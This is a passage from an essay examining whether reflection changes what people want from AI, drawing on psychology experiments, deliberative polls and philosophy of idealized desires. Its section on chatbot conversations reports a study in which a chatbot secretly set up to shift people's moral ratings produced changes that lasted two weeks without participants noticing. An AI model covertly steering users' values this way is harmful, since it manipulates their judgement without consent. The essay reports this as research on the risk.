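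Bostrom also has a partial answer to this. Some purposes come from our ties to other people and to traditions, and they can require our own effort. A friend might want her translation of a poem and nobody else's, for instance to read at a wedding, and that would be a real reason to translate it. But if the friend asked only to make her feel needed, he would be a little like the clients in Nozick's tank. It isn't clear that genuine requests could replace a career of being useful to strangers.

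The advice to drop a stand-in when it no longer serves the end would be wrong for a translator who valued being needed for its own sake. If she is no longer needed, she has lost something she cared about, and it would be a mistake to tell her that more reflection would show she had only ever wanted good translations.

### Which wishes survive

The same approach gives provisional verdicts on common wishes about AI. The last column of the table is a judgement about how people would probably answer, not a survey result.

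| Wish | A case that separates it from its usual benefits | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Automate my email | Your evenings are already free and the inbox doesn't bother you | Nearly everyone loses interest, so it is a means |
| Get my work done faster | Your workload halves and your pay stays the same | Mostly a means, except for people who enjoy getting a lot done |
| Earn more money | You and everyone you care about can have whatever money buys, for life | Mostly a means, but an end for some savers |
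| Get better at my craft | AI does the craft better and your income is safe | Often an end |
| Do work that people need | AI meets the need | Can be an end, but its condition fails |
| Make my own decisions | An adviser would always choose what you would later judge best | People differ |
| Be financially independent | A trustworthy patron pays for everything, for life | People differ |

The last two are hard to judge because control and independence also protect people against things going wrong. People who fear losing their autonomy to AI only because they expect it to decide badly should be willing to let the perfect adviser choose. But hardly anyone has met an adviser who is never wrong or a patron who never changes their mind, so people who say no may not have imagined one. Others will understand the case and still refuse because they want their lives to result from their own choices,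 including some poor ones.

Two people can disagree about this without either being wrong about the facts or confused about cause and effect. One would gladly let the adviser choose their career, home and pension, and would spend the time saved with friends. The other would feel no longer in control of their own life. More information about the adviser wouldn't resolve the disagreement, since both already believe it is always right.

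The claim that people's first answers name means therefore fits email, speed and most wishes for money well, but fits craft and some wishes about control poorly. Many real answers name both a means and an end. People in the professional excellence category of Anthropic's interviews want to hand over routine tasks so they can do more meaningful work. They describe handing over the tasks as a means, but the meaningful work may already be an end. If it is, an interviewer who keeps asking what that work is for will get a less accurate answer than the one before.

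## What experiments on reflection have found

According to the reflection claim, people who think carefully about what they want from AI will replace their first wish with one that is closer to an end. To test this directly, researchers would record people's wishes, have half of them reflect, and then record everyone's wishes again. Nobody seems to have done quite that with the open question of what people want from AI. But researchers have had people reflect on narrower questions about AI, and on jam, posters and moral dilemmas, and the results give some idea of what a direct test might find.

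### Reflecting on how an AI should behave

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system in which a language model helps people work out what they think of an AI agent's behaviour. In the first study, 21 participants from the University of Waterloo watched a blue agent move around a small grid, collecting apples and garbage from orchards that belonged to it and three other agents. They had to decide whether the blue agent was behaving respectfully.

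Each participant commented on a few examples. GPT-3.5, now an old model, guessed which features the person was judging by, suggested others they might have overlooked, and asked whether any of these mattered. Participants who changed their minds could revise their comments. The model then asked about the examples it was least sure of, and used the whole conversation to predict the person's verdicts on new cases.

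Its predictions were right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that received comments on examples but held no reflective dialogue scored 59%. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk, and the scores were 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. With so few people, the size of the second improvement is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 4 to 27 percentage points).

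The model's predictions may have improved because participants already had a settled idea of respect and the dialogue brought out more of it, which would be disclosure. Or the model may have suggested a feature that a participant then adopted and used to judge the later cases. The model had read the conversation, so it would have predicted better either way. Participants labelled their test cases only after the dialogue, so we can't tell how they would have judged them before.

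There is some evidence that reflection changes people's views, and some that it discloses views they already held. Several participants said the suggestions had changed their idea of respect, but only 7 of the 21 revised their comments, as did only one of the nine in the second study. Blair and colleagues think reflection helped even when people's opinions were fixed, which fits disclosure better.

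Neither explanation has much to do with ends. A participant who began by caring only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard and finished with seven criteria would have a more detailed idea of respect, but we still wouldn't know whether they valued respect for its own sake. In the car study, a simple neural network trained on 30 of each person's verdicts was right 79% of the time, so with enough examples, people's choices were a better guide than what they said in the dialogue.

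### The values behind an opinion

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to move from people's opinions to something closer to their ends. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant where they can reconnect with an old friend wants it to be open and to be intimate enough for a real conversation, but only the intimacy counts as a value under this definition.

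One study recruited 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person chose a difficult question that someone might ask ChatGPT, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and said what ChatGPT should take into account. GPT-4 then interviewed them. If they offered a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good the rule was meant to protect, or ask for a story about a time they had lived by it. It checked that the answers weren't merely means to something else and wrote them up as a "values card", which the person could edit. 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who had started with a slogan like "Abortion is murder".

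This is weaker evidence than it sounds that almost everyone has an end behind their opinion, because the procedure makes such a result likely. Like a laddering interviewer, GPT-4 kept asking until it had a value, and by design it filtered out instrumental criteria. A participant who only wanted the girl to get accurate medical information would have had to come up with something more. Most participants did agree that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. That is some evidence that the process revealed values they already held, although people may readily accept a well-written and flattering description of themselves.

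The second half of the method comes closer to testing whether reflection improves people's values. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a person moves from one participant's value to another's, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting map, which they call a *moral graph*, had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop in which the arrows led back to where they started. If people had answered at random, there would presumably have been more loops.

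But the researchers had GPT-4 write each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could check this by having GPT-4 also write a story in the opposite direction for every pair and seeing how many people approved of that one too.

Participants also judged a character's change of values rather than going through one themselves. At the end, the researchers showed each person their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. So people can accept that a stranger's value is wiser than theirs, but we don't know how many began to live by it or still thought it wiser a week later.

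### Before and after deliberation

In a *deliberative poll*, researchers survey a representative group, give its members balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) held one about AI glasses in November 2025, with 319 participants from the United States. Among other things, participants rated three proposals about how the glasses should decide what to record:

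| Proposal | Support, before → after | Oppose, before → after | Don't know or no answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process my surroundings and decide for themselves what to capture | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% | 13.3% → 3.9% |
| The glasses work out what to capture but ask my permission first | 41.3% → 46.0% | 29.4% → 32.9% | 14.9% → 4.4% |
| I control when the glasses process my surroundings, and they capture only what I direct | 72.5% → 85.5% | 8.5% → 3.4% | 10.0% → 1.9% |

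User control was the most popular proposal before deliberation, and support for it rose by 13 points afterwards. Much of that rise could have come from people who had no opinion at first, since that group shrank by about 8 points. Many participants probably hadn't thought about AI glasses before the event and were forming a first view rather than replacing an immature one.

Some participants seem to have changed their views about means. They worried that glasses that record constantly would invade other people's privacy or leak sensitive data, and someone who hadn't considered this could turn against such glasses without changing what they value. One participant wanted "full control and independence" over how they used the glasses, which might be an end. Participants rated policies but weren't asked what they wanted the policies for, so the survey can't distinguish means from ends. In either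 case, deliberation made people keener on glasses that do only what they're told, which would be surprising if reflection generally made people want AI to look past their instructions.

A control group filled in both surveys without deliberating, but the lab's report compares the two groups only on their views before the event. News about AI, or answering the same questions twice, could therefore explain part of the change. One in five participants also agreed that the online platform, which used AI to help moderate the discussions, had sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

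An earlier poll in the same series was much larger. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend in October 2023 when 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. In all four countries, more participants thought AI had a positive impact after the discussions than before. The share rose from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain and from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States. The share who had used ChatGPT or something similar also rose, by between 7 and 12 points. Some participants therefore tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys, and this may have changed their minds more than the discussions did.

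Chang and colleagues stress that unchanged opinions are also informative, because participants kept them after hearing the arguments against them. The same applies to wishes about AI that people still hold after thinking hard about them.

### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

All these studies assume that reflection brings people closer to what they really want, but some well-known psychology experiments suggest that it can take them further away.

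In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The ratings of students who wrote about something unrelated agreed fairly well with the experts' rankings, with an average correlation of 0.55. The average was only 0.11 for students who wrote down their reasons.

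A student who loves a jam that experts dislike isn't making a mistake, so this result alone doesn't show that the students' preferences got worse. A poster experiment that Wilson and several colleagues published in 1993 used a better standard, the students' own later satisfaction. Students chose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a famous painting or a humorous picture, such as a cat with a caption. Almost everyone who chose without first analysing their reasons took a painting, but about a third of those who did analyse them took a humorous poster. When the researchers phoned a few weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters on average.

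Wilson and his colleagues suggest that people don't have full access to why they like something, so they give reasons that are easy to think of and put into words, then adjust their preference to match. It may be easier to say what is funny about a picture of a cat than what is beautiful about a Monet, but people tire of the joke sooner.

If this is right, reflection could move some wishes about AI away from ends. The reasons we give for wanting something for its own sake tend to sound weak ("I just like it"), whereas almost any means has a respectable purpose. For example, someone who wants help writing songs might write them mostly for pleasure but also hope to sell a few. Selling songs is the easier motive to explain, so after an hour of listing reasons, they might ask for an AI that writes hits.

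We know less about how far the effect extends. Halberstadt and Levine found in 1999 that basketball fans predicted the results of games less accurately after analysing their reasons. McMackin and Slovic reported in 2000 that giving reasons made people worse at predicting how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating the length of the US coastline. Earlier work by Wilson's group also suggests that explaining attitudes is less disruptive for people who know a lot about the subject. Most of this evidence comes from fairly small studies with different tasks, not from large replications of the jam and poster experiments, so we shouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers. Analysing reasons is probably riskier when a choice depends on taste, and more helpful when it depends on working something out. If so, it should help people more with correcting means than with finding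 ends.

### Defending a choice you never made

Giving reasons for a preference can also hide the fact that it isn't one's own. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice, but on some trials they used a magician's trick to swap in the rejected photograph. People noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of these trials. In most of the others, they showed what the researchers called *choice blindness*, explaining why they preferred a face they had just turned down and sometimes mentioning features that only this face had.

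In a 2012 study, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tested views on moral issues, which people may care about more than the faces of strangers. They gave 160 people a questionnaire and secretly reversed some of the statements after people had answered. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed position as their own, and many argued for it.

A later study by Strandberg and colleagues (2018) is the most worrying for the reflection claim, because people examined views that had come from the experimenters, gave reasons for them and kept them. The researchers secretly altered participants' answers about political issues, and participants corrected only about half of the alterations. A week later, participants' attitudes had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had been asked to give arguments for the attitudes. A second experiment,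 with 232 participants, replicated this.

In some of the interviews about AI described earlier, the interviewer proposed a deeper goal and the person agreed. The choice blindness studies suggest that such agreement is weak evidence that the person already had that goal, even if they then explain it fluently.

Other researchers doubt that people always have a preference to find. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran from 1971 onwards, people considered two gambles, one with a very good chance of winning a small amount and the other with a poor chance of winning more. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Neither the choice nor the price seems to be the one that reveals their true preference.

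Blair and colleagues take this research as a reason for more reflection, because if people construct their preferences on the spot, it is better to do so with some care. That seems right as practical advice, but if preferences are constructed this way, it weakens the claim that a reflected wish is what the person wanted all along. Someone with no settled view about whether AI should help with their novel could give one careful answer after a dialogue about royalties and an incompatible one after a dialogue about craftsmanship.

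### Neutral and slanted conversations

Chatbots are an obvious way to help millions of people reflect, so it matters how talking to one affects their values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 200 US adults gave advice on other people's real dilemmas. In one, a person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where they and their partner liked living.

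Three quarters of the participants discussed the second of three dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending an action or advocating any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written text that restated the dilemma's considerations. After each dilemma, all participants filled in a standard questionnaire about their values.

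Right after the conversation with a chatbot, people gave more weight to personal goals, especially success and status, relative to social ones such as caring for others. Compared with people who had only read the text, they shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 6 (a third to a half of a standard deviation). All three chatbots shifted people in the same direction. By the next dilemma, later in the same session, the difference had almost disappeared.

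The values on this questionnaire are closer to ends than email is, so if the researchers hadn't measured them again later, the shift could have looked like a change of ends. But it faded quickly, so the conversation more likely changed which of their existing ends people had in mind. People who state their wishes for AI right after a thoughtful conversation might therefore give an answer they would no longer give soon afterwards. Rahman and colleagues didn't ask about wishes for AI. Everyone in the second task also saw some AI-written text, so the experiment can't show what effect thinking alone would have had.

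The fact that a shift lasts is not enough reason to trust it. In Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people rated how immoral certain actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that was secretly set up to change their ratings. For the other four, they talked to a different chatbot about something unrelated to morality.

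The first chatbot argued for leniency if a person had rated an action as very immoral, and for strictness if they had rated it as fairly harmless. On a nine-point scale, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for strictness, and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. Two weeks later, the averages were 4.7 and 7.0. Ratings of cases that people hadn't discussed stayed the same. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them.

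The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate something twice. The undiscussed cases started near the middle on average, so they aren't a perfect comparison. The researchers report that further analyses rule out this drift as the explanation. But the size of the effect is uncertain because the study had 53 people, with only 26 in the comparison that includes strictness.

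Still, the same method made people stricter about some cases and more lenient about others, and both changes lasted. If a person were pushed in opposite directions on the same case, at most one push could lead them to what they would think after good reflection. A lasting new wish could equally come from good reflection or from a chatbot with an agenda, and we can't tell which by asking people whether the chatbot was convincing.

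### Approving of reflection without doing any

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Eric Landgrebe, supervised by Beth Barnes, ran three online surveys in the United States that asked people directly what they think about changing their minds. The first had about 1,000 participants. According to *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, participants disagreed strongly about questions such as whether abortion is immoral, and a substantial fraction said their view wouldn't change even if they came to different beliefs about facts the researchers considered relevant.

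Most people who thought that early abortion was not immoral said they would still think so if there were strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious. More than 80% thought they were somewhat or very unlikely to change their moral beliefs in the next ten years.

This seems to count against the reflection claim, because learning new facts is the least controversial part of reflection. But the researchers may have picked facts that didn't matter to people's reasons, although they chose them using open-ended answers from earlier versions. Someone who thinks a woman has the right to decide what happens to her body might consider the consciousness of the fetus irrelevant. Their view would then depend on a value that new facts of this kind don't affect.

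People may also be poor judges of how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) found that people at every age thought their personality, values and tastes had changed more in the past decade than they would in the next. So people's predictions that they won't change their minds are probably not very reliable.

The same participants liked the idea of society settling its disagreements through some kind of reflection. The researchers asked about seven ways to reach a good policy, including democracy, a debate between well-intentioned experts, and thinking about the issue for a very long time. They also asked people to imagine a future society whose members were all wise, well informed and well meaning. Even when that society reached the opposite of a participant's own view on abortion, people on average leaned towards accepting the result for every procedure except relying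 on what friends and family agree with.

That is surprisingly open-minded for people who said they wouldn't change their own view. Part of it may be a tendency to agree with survey statements. Participants also mostly expected each procedure to produce something a bit closer to their current view, and those who expected this more strongly tended to approve more. The correlations were all below 0.5, so this expectation probably doesn't explain all of the approval.

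In the second survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tried to eliminate the support. Rewording the questions made little difference. Support dropped when they told participants that the decision-makers had different political or moral views from theirs, or reminded them that humans have flaws. It also dropped a lot when they replaced the wise and benevolent people of the future with equally wise and benevolent AIs. They conclude that people will hand power to such a procedure as long as they think trustworthy humans control it.

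A third survey, again with 1,000 people, asked what instructions a very capable AI should follow. In one option, which was close to Yudkowsky's volition, the AI would do what it believed its users would do if they had a very long time to think. Options that involved reflection were generally more popular than the others, and the most popular was for the AI to consider many possible outcomes and choose the best one for society. Letting the company decide was the least popular. Doing whatever the users want was also popular, except when the AI was advising a government.

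Respondents to these surveys did no reflecting beyond what it takes to fill in a questionnaire. The results show that many Americans like the idea of reflection, at least when humans do it. But someone may approve of AI that follows their considered wishes and still want help with their career after the AI tells them that they would care less about it if they thought for ten years.

### What a decisive study would need

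Researchers could use existing methods to test directly whether reflection would change people's wishes for AI. They would ask people what they want from AI, what goal it would serve, how likely they think it is to achieve that goal, and whether they would still want it if they had already achieved the goal. The answers would let researchers tell whether reflection had revealed a goal people already held, corrected their view of how to reach it, or changed the goal itself.

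The researchers would then randomly assign people to three groups. One would get facts and questions to help them reflect on their wish, another would get only the facts, and a control group would spend the same time on something unrelated. Comparing the first two groups would show whether a change came from reflection or just from the information, and the control group would show how many people change their answer anyway. Suppose 10% of people would change their main wish within a month without any intervention, and reflection raises this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study would need about 200 people in each group.

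The prompts would have to allow people to answer that nothing lies behind the wish, which the question about a "larger hope" in Anthropic's interviews didn't do. But careful wording isn't enough, because the chatbots in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues had neutral instructions and still shifted people's values. It would help to use several interviewers, both human and AI, and check whether people end up with the same wish whichever one they get.

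The researchers should also wait at least a few weeks before asking again, ideally in different words and with a different interviewer. A delay would filter out shifts that fade within the hour, but not the lasting shifts that a persuasive chatbot can produce.

That would require people to say whether they endorse the new wish once they know how they came to have it. Researchers could show each person their first and later wishes without saying which was which, and ask which one they would want an AI to act on. It would be sensible to include a third wish that the person had never expressed, given how many people defended choices they never made. If people picked this third wish nearly as often as their later one, we would learn very little from their endorsement.

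## Whether a reflected wish deserves more weight than a stated one

If researchers ran that study and found that a month of careful thought changes what many people want from AI, we still wouldn't know which wish deserves more weight. According to the *full-information theories* mentioned earlier, a person's good is what they would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. If a theory like this is right, the reflected wish deserves more weight because it determines what is good for the person.

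### Three versions of the idea

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces these theories to Mill's test of competent judges. Roughly, if you are fully acquainted with two things and, leaving morality aside, prefer one for its own sake, that one does more for your well-being.

Henry Sidgwick gave a more exact version in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). On this account, what is desirable for a person is what they would desire if they thought they could get it and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. The emotional forecast matters because someone who wants AI to take over their job may know that they would no longer have colleagues, but not how a weekday morning without them would feel. Sidgwick thought this account was incomplete, since he believed that the idea of a person's good also includes a demand of reason to pursue it.

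Richard Brandt turned the forecast into a procedure he called *cognitive psychotherapy* in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). The person confronts a desire with the relevant facts, repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at the right times. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this process or arise from it, and irrational if it would fade. Only information and logic may influence the result, so nobody may use their prestige, rewards, loaded language or an artificially induced mood to sway the person.

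A man who grew up poor might want AI to make him as rich as possible. After repeatedly picturing how little a second million would change his days, he might want it less. But Brandt accepted whatever desires survived this procedure, so a craving too deep for any fact to change would count as rational. The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that picturing facts vividly can also distort desires, since a person who kept imagining the insides of their fellow diners might no longer want to eat with them.

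In Peter Railton's version, from *Facts and Values* (1986), your good is what an adviser would want the actual you to want, where the adviser is you with full and vivid information and no errors in reasoning. In an example from another of his papers, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear liquids.

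The adviser solves a problem for simpler accounts, which equate a person's good with whatever their fully informed self would want for itself. A fully informed student has nothing left to learn and so has no use for an AI tutor. On the simpler accounts, a tutor would therefore do the actual student no good. But the informed student may well recommend a tutor if asked what the actual student should want.

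These are mostly theories of a person's own well-being, and Sobel notes that their defenders usually exclude some informed desires, to allow for people knowingly sacrificing their own good. Many wishes about AI are for other people's benefit, such as a cure for a disease the person will never have. So even a correct theory of well-being wouldn't rank all of someone's wishes.

### Why improve a desire if desires set the standard?

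Most defenders of full-information theories are *subjectivists*. They hold that a thing is good for you because you have the right sort of desire for it, and that there is no independent fact about your good that the desire could get right. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) argues that this leaves them without a reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones.

He uses the analogy of checking a watch. You might check that the battery is charged before relying on the watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the reading determined the time, you would have no such reason to check. Subjectivists think our desires determine what is valuable, so it is unclear why they want to correct those desires through reflection first.

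Enoch considers other answers subjectivists could give. They could say that informed desires give more plausible results than actual ones, but then they seem to have adjusted the theory to fit verdicts they already believed. They could also appeal to ordinary practice, since people who wonder what would be good for them do try to imagine the options more fully. Enoch thinks people do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent truth to find. He concedes that his argument has much less force against philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary notion of value. As Sobel observes, Brandt and Railton both did so, which makes Enoch's conclusion narrower than it first seems.

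A similar difficulty affects more general defences of reflection. Hilary Kornblith argued in 2012 that reflection is not a reliable route to the truth, partly because people often misidentify their own reasons. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, replies that Kornblith's evidence concerns people thinking alone and doesn't show that people who reason together do badly. Both judge reflection by whether it leads to true beliefs. That test works when someone reconsiders whether an assistant will save them ten hours a week, but if they come to care less about their career, a subjectivist has no true answer to compare the result with.

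Sobel replies to Enoch that there is an independent fact to get right, but that it is a fact about what the option would be like rather than about its value. Someone who wants to marry their high-school sweetheart may be picturing a marriage that the two of them could never have. Their desire is then in a sense for something they have imagined rather than for the marriage as it would be. Information makes a desire more truly a desire for its object, and subjectivists can care about that without tacitly assuming a standard of value.

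Sobel compares this to a careful ice-cream tasting. The organisers have people cleanse their palates between samples and vary the order, so that each person gets an accurate impression of every flavour. They can design all this without knowing which flavour will win, so they haven't rigged the result. Sobel also denies that informed desires are alien to a person who has only uninformed ones. Visitors to a town ask locals where to eat, and it would be odd for them to refuse advice because it might change what they wanted.

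This seems a good answer to Enoch, though a limited one. It covers mistakes about what an end would be like as well as mistakes about means. A woman might want, for its own sake, to live alone in a forest while AI handles everything else. If she is picturing birdsong and most days would be damp and silent, it is hard to see why anyone should help her get that life without telling her.

But Sobel's reply justifies only the improvements that give a person a truer picture of the options, not those that make the person calmer, kinder or more consistent. It also doesn't cover cases where the person's picture was already accurate. The accountant's colleague in the earlier example enjoys getting a lot of good work done and knows exactly what that is like. If ten years of philosophy would leave him indifferent to it, that change would not correct a false impression.

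Sobel discusses a further doubt, raised by an anonymous referee. Perhaps the ice-cream taster had all along wanted a flavour she would enjoy, and only learned from tasting which one that was, in which case her correction was one of means. Sobel responds that Enoch can't use this point, because Enoch rejects special treatment for corrections of means. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but it doesn't show that the referee was wrong. Donald Hubin had already proposed that subjectivists rely on what people actually want for its own sake, and treat disappointment as a sign that a person never wanted the thing for its own sake. His approach would handle Fred's diamond and the email assistant without imagining a better-informed person.

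### One person can't sample every life

Full-information theories require a person to compare possible lives with an accurate sense of each. In papers from 1988 to 1995, David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and David Sobel argued that nobody could do this, however well informed.

Sobel's simplest example is a first kiss. You could have had yours with many different people, and to compare them you would need to know what each would have been like as a first kiss. But after a few, you can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never kissed anyone. Forgetting each one before the next would help, but to choose, you would have to remember them all at once, and it isn't clear that a person with all those memories would react to any of them as the original person would have.

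Some ways of life also depend on not knowing about others. Sobel used the example of an Amish life, which may be different for someone who has never considered the alternatives. Velleman pointed out that different accurate representations of the same facts, such as words or pictures, can move us differently. Rosati thought that appreciating some lives takes a particular character. A timid person might need to become bold to see the appeal of an adventurous life, and it is doubtful that any one character could fully appreciate every life.

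Wishes about AI raise some new cases of this problem. A young translator might wonder whether she would be happier learning Japanese the slow way or having AI translate everything for her. To know what the slow way is like, she has to spend years needing the language. A version of her who has also lived with perfect translation knows that she never needed it, and may therefore find the grammar exercises pointless.

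The objection most damages the idea of a complete ranking of lives, which people rarely need. Somebody choosing between an AI that drafts their email and one that only sorts it can try each for a fortnight, and the first trial probably won't ruin their judgement of the second. In 2009, Sobel, who helped to invent the objection, still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being. But the problem gets worse for larger choices, and the argument about immature wishes is meant to apply to large questions about how people want to live.

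### Eight people who would change their minds

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines a broader view he calls *idealizing subjectivism*. On this view, something is valuable for its own sake, relative to a person, exactly when, and because, they would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. The attitudes might be desires, judgements or commitments, and the process might give the person full information, more empathy, more willpower or greater consistency. "Because" here means that the thing's value comes from those attitudes, so the process does not merely help the person notice a value that was already there.

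Carlsmith had some sympathy for the view, and begins with eight cases that make it attractive.

| Person | What they want or think now | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Alfred | Wants his puppy, Doggo, to be happy | Learning that Doggo is a robot with no consciousness |
| Betty | Feels passionately about a cause | Learning that her feelings come from a desire to impress a friend and fit in |
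| Cindy | Tries to raise people's average well-being | Learning what this implies in odd cases, after which she would try to raise the total |
| Denny | Wants a grand piano more than to give $10,000 to a malaria charity | Vividly imagining the lives the money would save |
| Ernesto | Can't bear to cut off his trapped hand, though he will otherwise die | Stepping back and thinking calmly |
| Francene | Prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York | Seeing that she keeps paying to swap tickets in a circle |
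| Giovanni | Thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save a suit, fine to buy a suit instead of saving a distant child, and that the cases are alike | Having to give up one of the three |
| Harriet | Wants her co-worker to suffer | Her own wish not to have this desire |

In every case the later attitude looks better, or at least no worse. But Carlsmith thinks only Alfred's case straightforwardly involves a mistake about means. Alfred wants to make a conscious animal happy, and trips to the park with Doggo don't do that, so he can correct his mistake without changing anything he wants for its own sake.

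Betty's case is different, even though she supports the cause in order to impress Beatrice. If impressing Beatrice were her end, correcting her means would involve finding a cause that Beatrice likes even more. But Betty would reject her feelings once she knew where they came from, because she doesn't want to be moved by that kind of influence. So we have to decide that this attitude should overrule her desire for Beatrice's approval.

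Denny already knows the money would probably save several lives. He would change his mind if he pictured them more vividly, but he could also spend an afternoon picturing twenty years of playing the piano just as vividly. Most of us think the lives matter more, which is presumably why we want him to picture them.

Francene has to give up one of her preferences to stop losing money, but consistency doesn't determine which one. Carlsmith supposes she would settle on ranking New York first, then San Francisco, then Los Angeles. She could equally drop her preference for New York over San Francisco, which would put San Francisco first and New York last.

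Harriet's malice and her wish to be rid of it are both desires, and Carlsmith asks why the second should take priority. A manager who feels sorry for the people he is about to dismiss might wish he didn't. His case has the same structure, yet few people would call the version of him without sympathy the ideal one. We side with Harriet's wish because we think malice is bad, not because a wish about a desire always has more authority than the desire itself.

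Carlsmith suspects that idealizing subjectivism sometimes appeals to people because they mistake it for the more familiar practice of correcting errors about means. The argument about AI risks the same confusion. It usually starts with a case like Fred's and then asks what people would want from AI "if they knew more", and the answer might be that they would stop caring about money or careers. Although the same phrase describes both cases, Fred keeps his end and these people don't, so their case needs a separate argument.

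### An adviser we couldn't understand

Carlsmith thinks that anything able to hold full information would be closer to a god than to the slightly better-read ordinary person philosophers often seem to have in mind. He imagines Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, and asks to see Galaxy Joe's ideal world.

It turns out to contain intricate patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrored machines. They are computing something the ordinary Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe thinks it is a little like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and admits it probably isn't conscious. The ordinary Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but Galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

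Even if Carlsmith would agree with Galaxy Joe after going through the same process, he still doesn't know whether Galaxy Joe has seen something precious or lost his way. He shows how odd it would be to defer to such a being by asking whether you should consult a galaxy-brained being that was once your dog Fido before deciding whether to have Fido put down. Few people would, even though Fido would also come to share that being's opinions if he went through the process.

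The same doubt arises in everyday choices. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask you to imagine buying a birthday present for your partner. You suspect that after many years of earnest moral reflection you would no longer think your partner deserved special treatment, and would spend the money on something else. Most people would buy the present anyway. They might be wrong to, but they understand what the present is and what it will do.

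It would help to be able to tell insight from manipulation. Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors in logic. If you are an altruist and learn that the novel would convert you too, it seems more like brainwashing, even though you would regard it as a revelation after reading it. A bliss machine raises the same question if everyone who tries it comes to think that time in the machine is the best thing in life.

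One possible test is whether the process would have worked whatever its message. The chatbot does badly on this test, since it argued some people into stricter moral judgements and others into more lenient ones. But people also grow attached to whichever town they were raised in, and we don't usually call that attachment illegitimate. The egoist novel may pass, since it could work only because of its content. If a speaker persuades a crowd that two plus two is five, we can dismiss the speaker by appealing to an independent truth, but subjectivists can't do this for ends.

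### Choosing how to reflect

Perhaps the person should decide which kinds of reflection count. Under Yudkowsky's clause about being "more the people we wished we were", the person's own attitudes already partly decide this. Carlsmith finds two ways to develop the idea and has doubts about both.

The first option is to use people's current attitudes about how to reflect. But people disagree with themselves about how to reflect, just as they do about what to want. Someone may trust both a calm evening alone and a long argument with friends, and the two could lead to different conclusions. This approach also leaves no way to correct a person's current opinion about reflection. If they were happy to reflect by staring at a hypnotic screen, whatever they concluded would count as authoritative.

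The alternative is to use the method people would choose if they were idealised, but this is circular, because we would first need to know which idealisation to use. Carlsmith compares it to defining the best voting procedure as the one that the best voting procedure would select. Requiring that people approve of the process afterwards doesn't help, because someone brainwashed into wanting nothing but paperclips would probably look back on the brainwashing as an improvement.

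Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem either. You could define your good as whatever ten copies of you would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies approving every step. But a hundred copies might have caught something the ten missed, and another hundred could check them.

A more radical position is that a person's immediate wants are not their preference at all. Some writers on extrapolated volition hold that nothing they are ready to say about the world today is their real preference, because they endorse a process of working out something better and its result doesn't exist yet. They add that the person must have authority over the process. If an AI system announced a preference on a person's behalf that conflicted with the outcome of any process they would have set up, it wouldn't be their preference.

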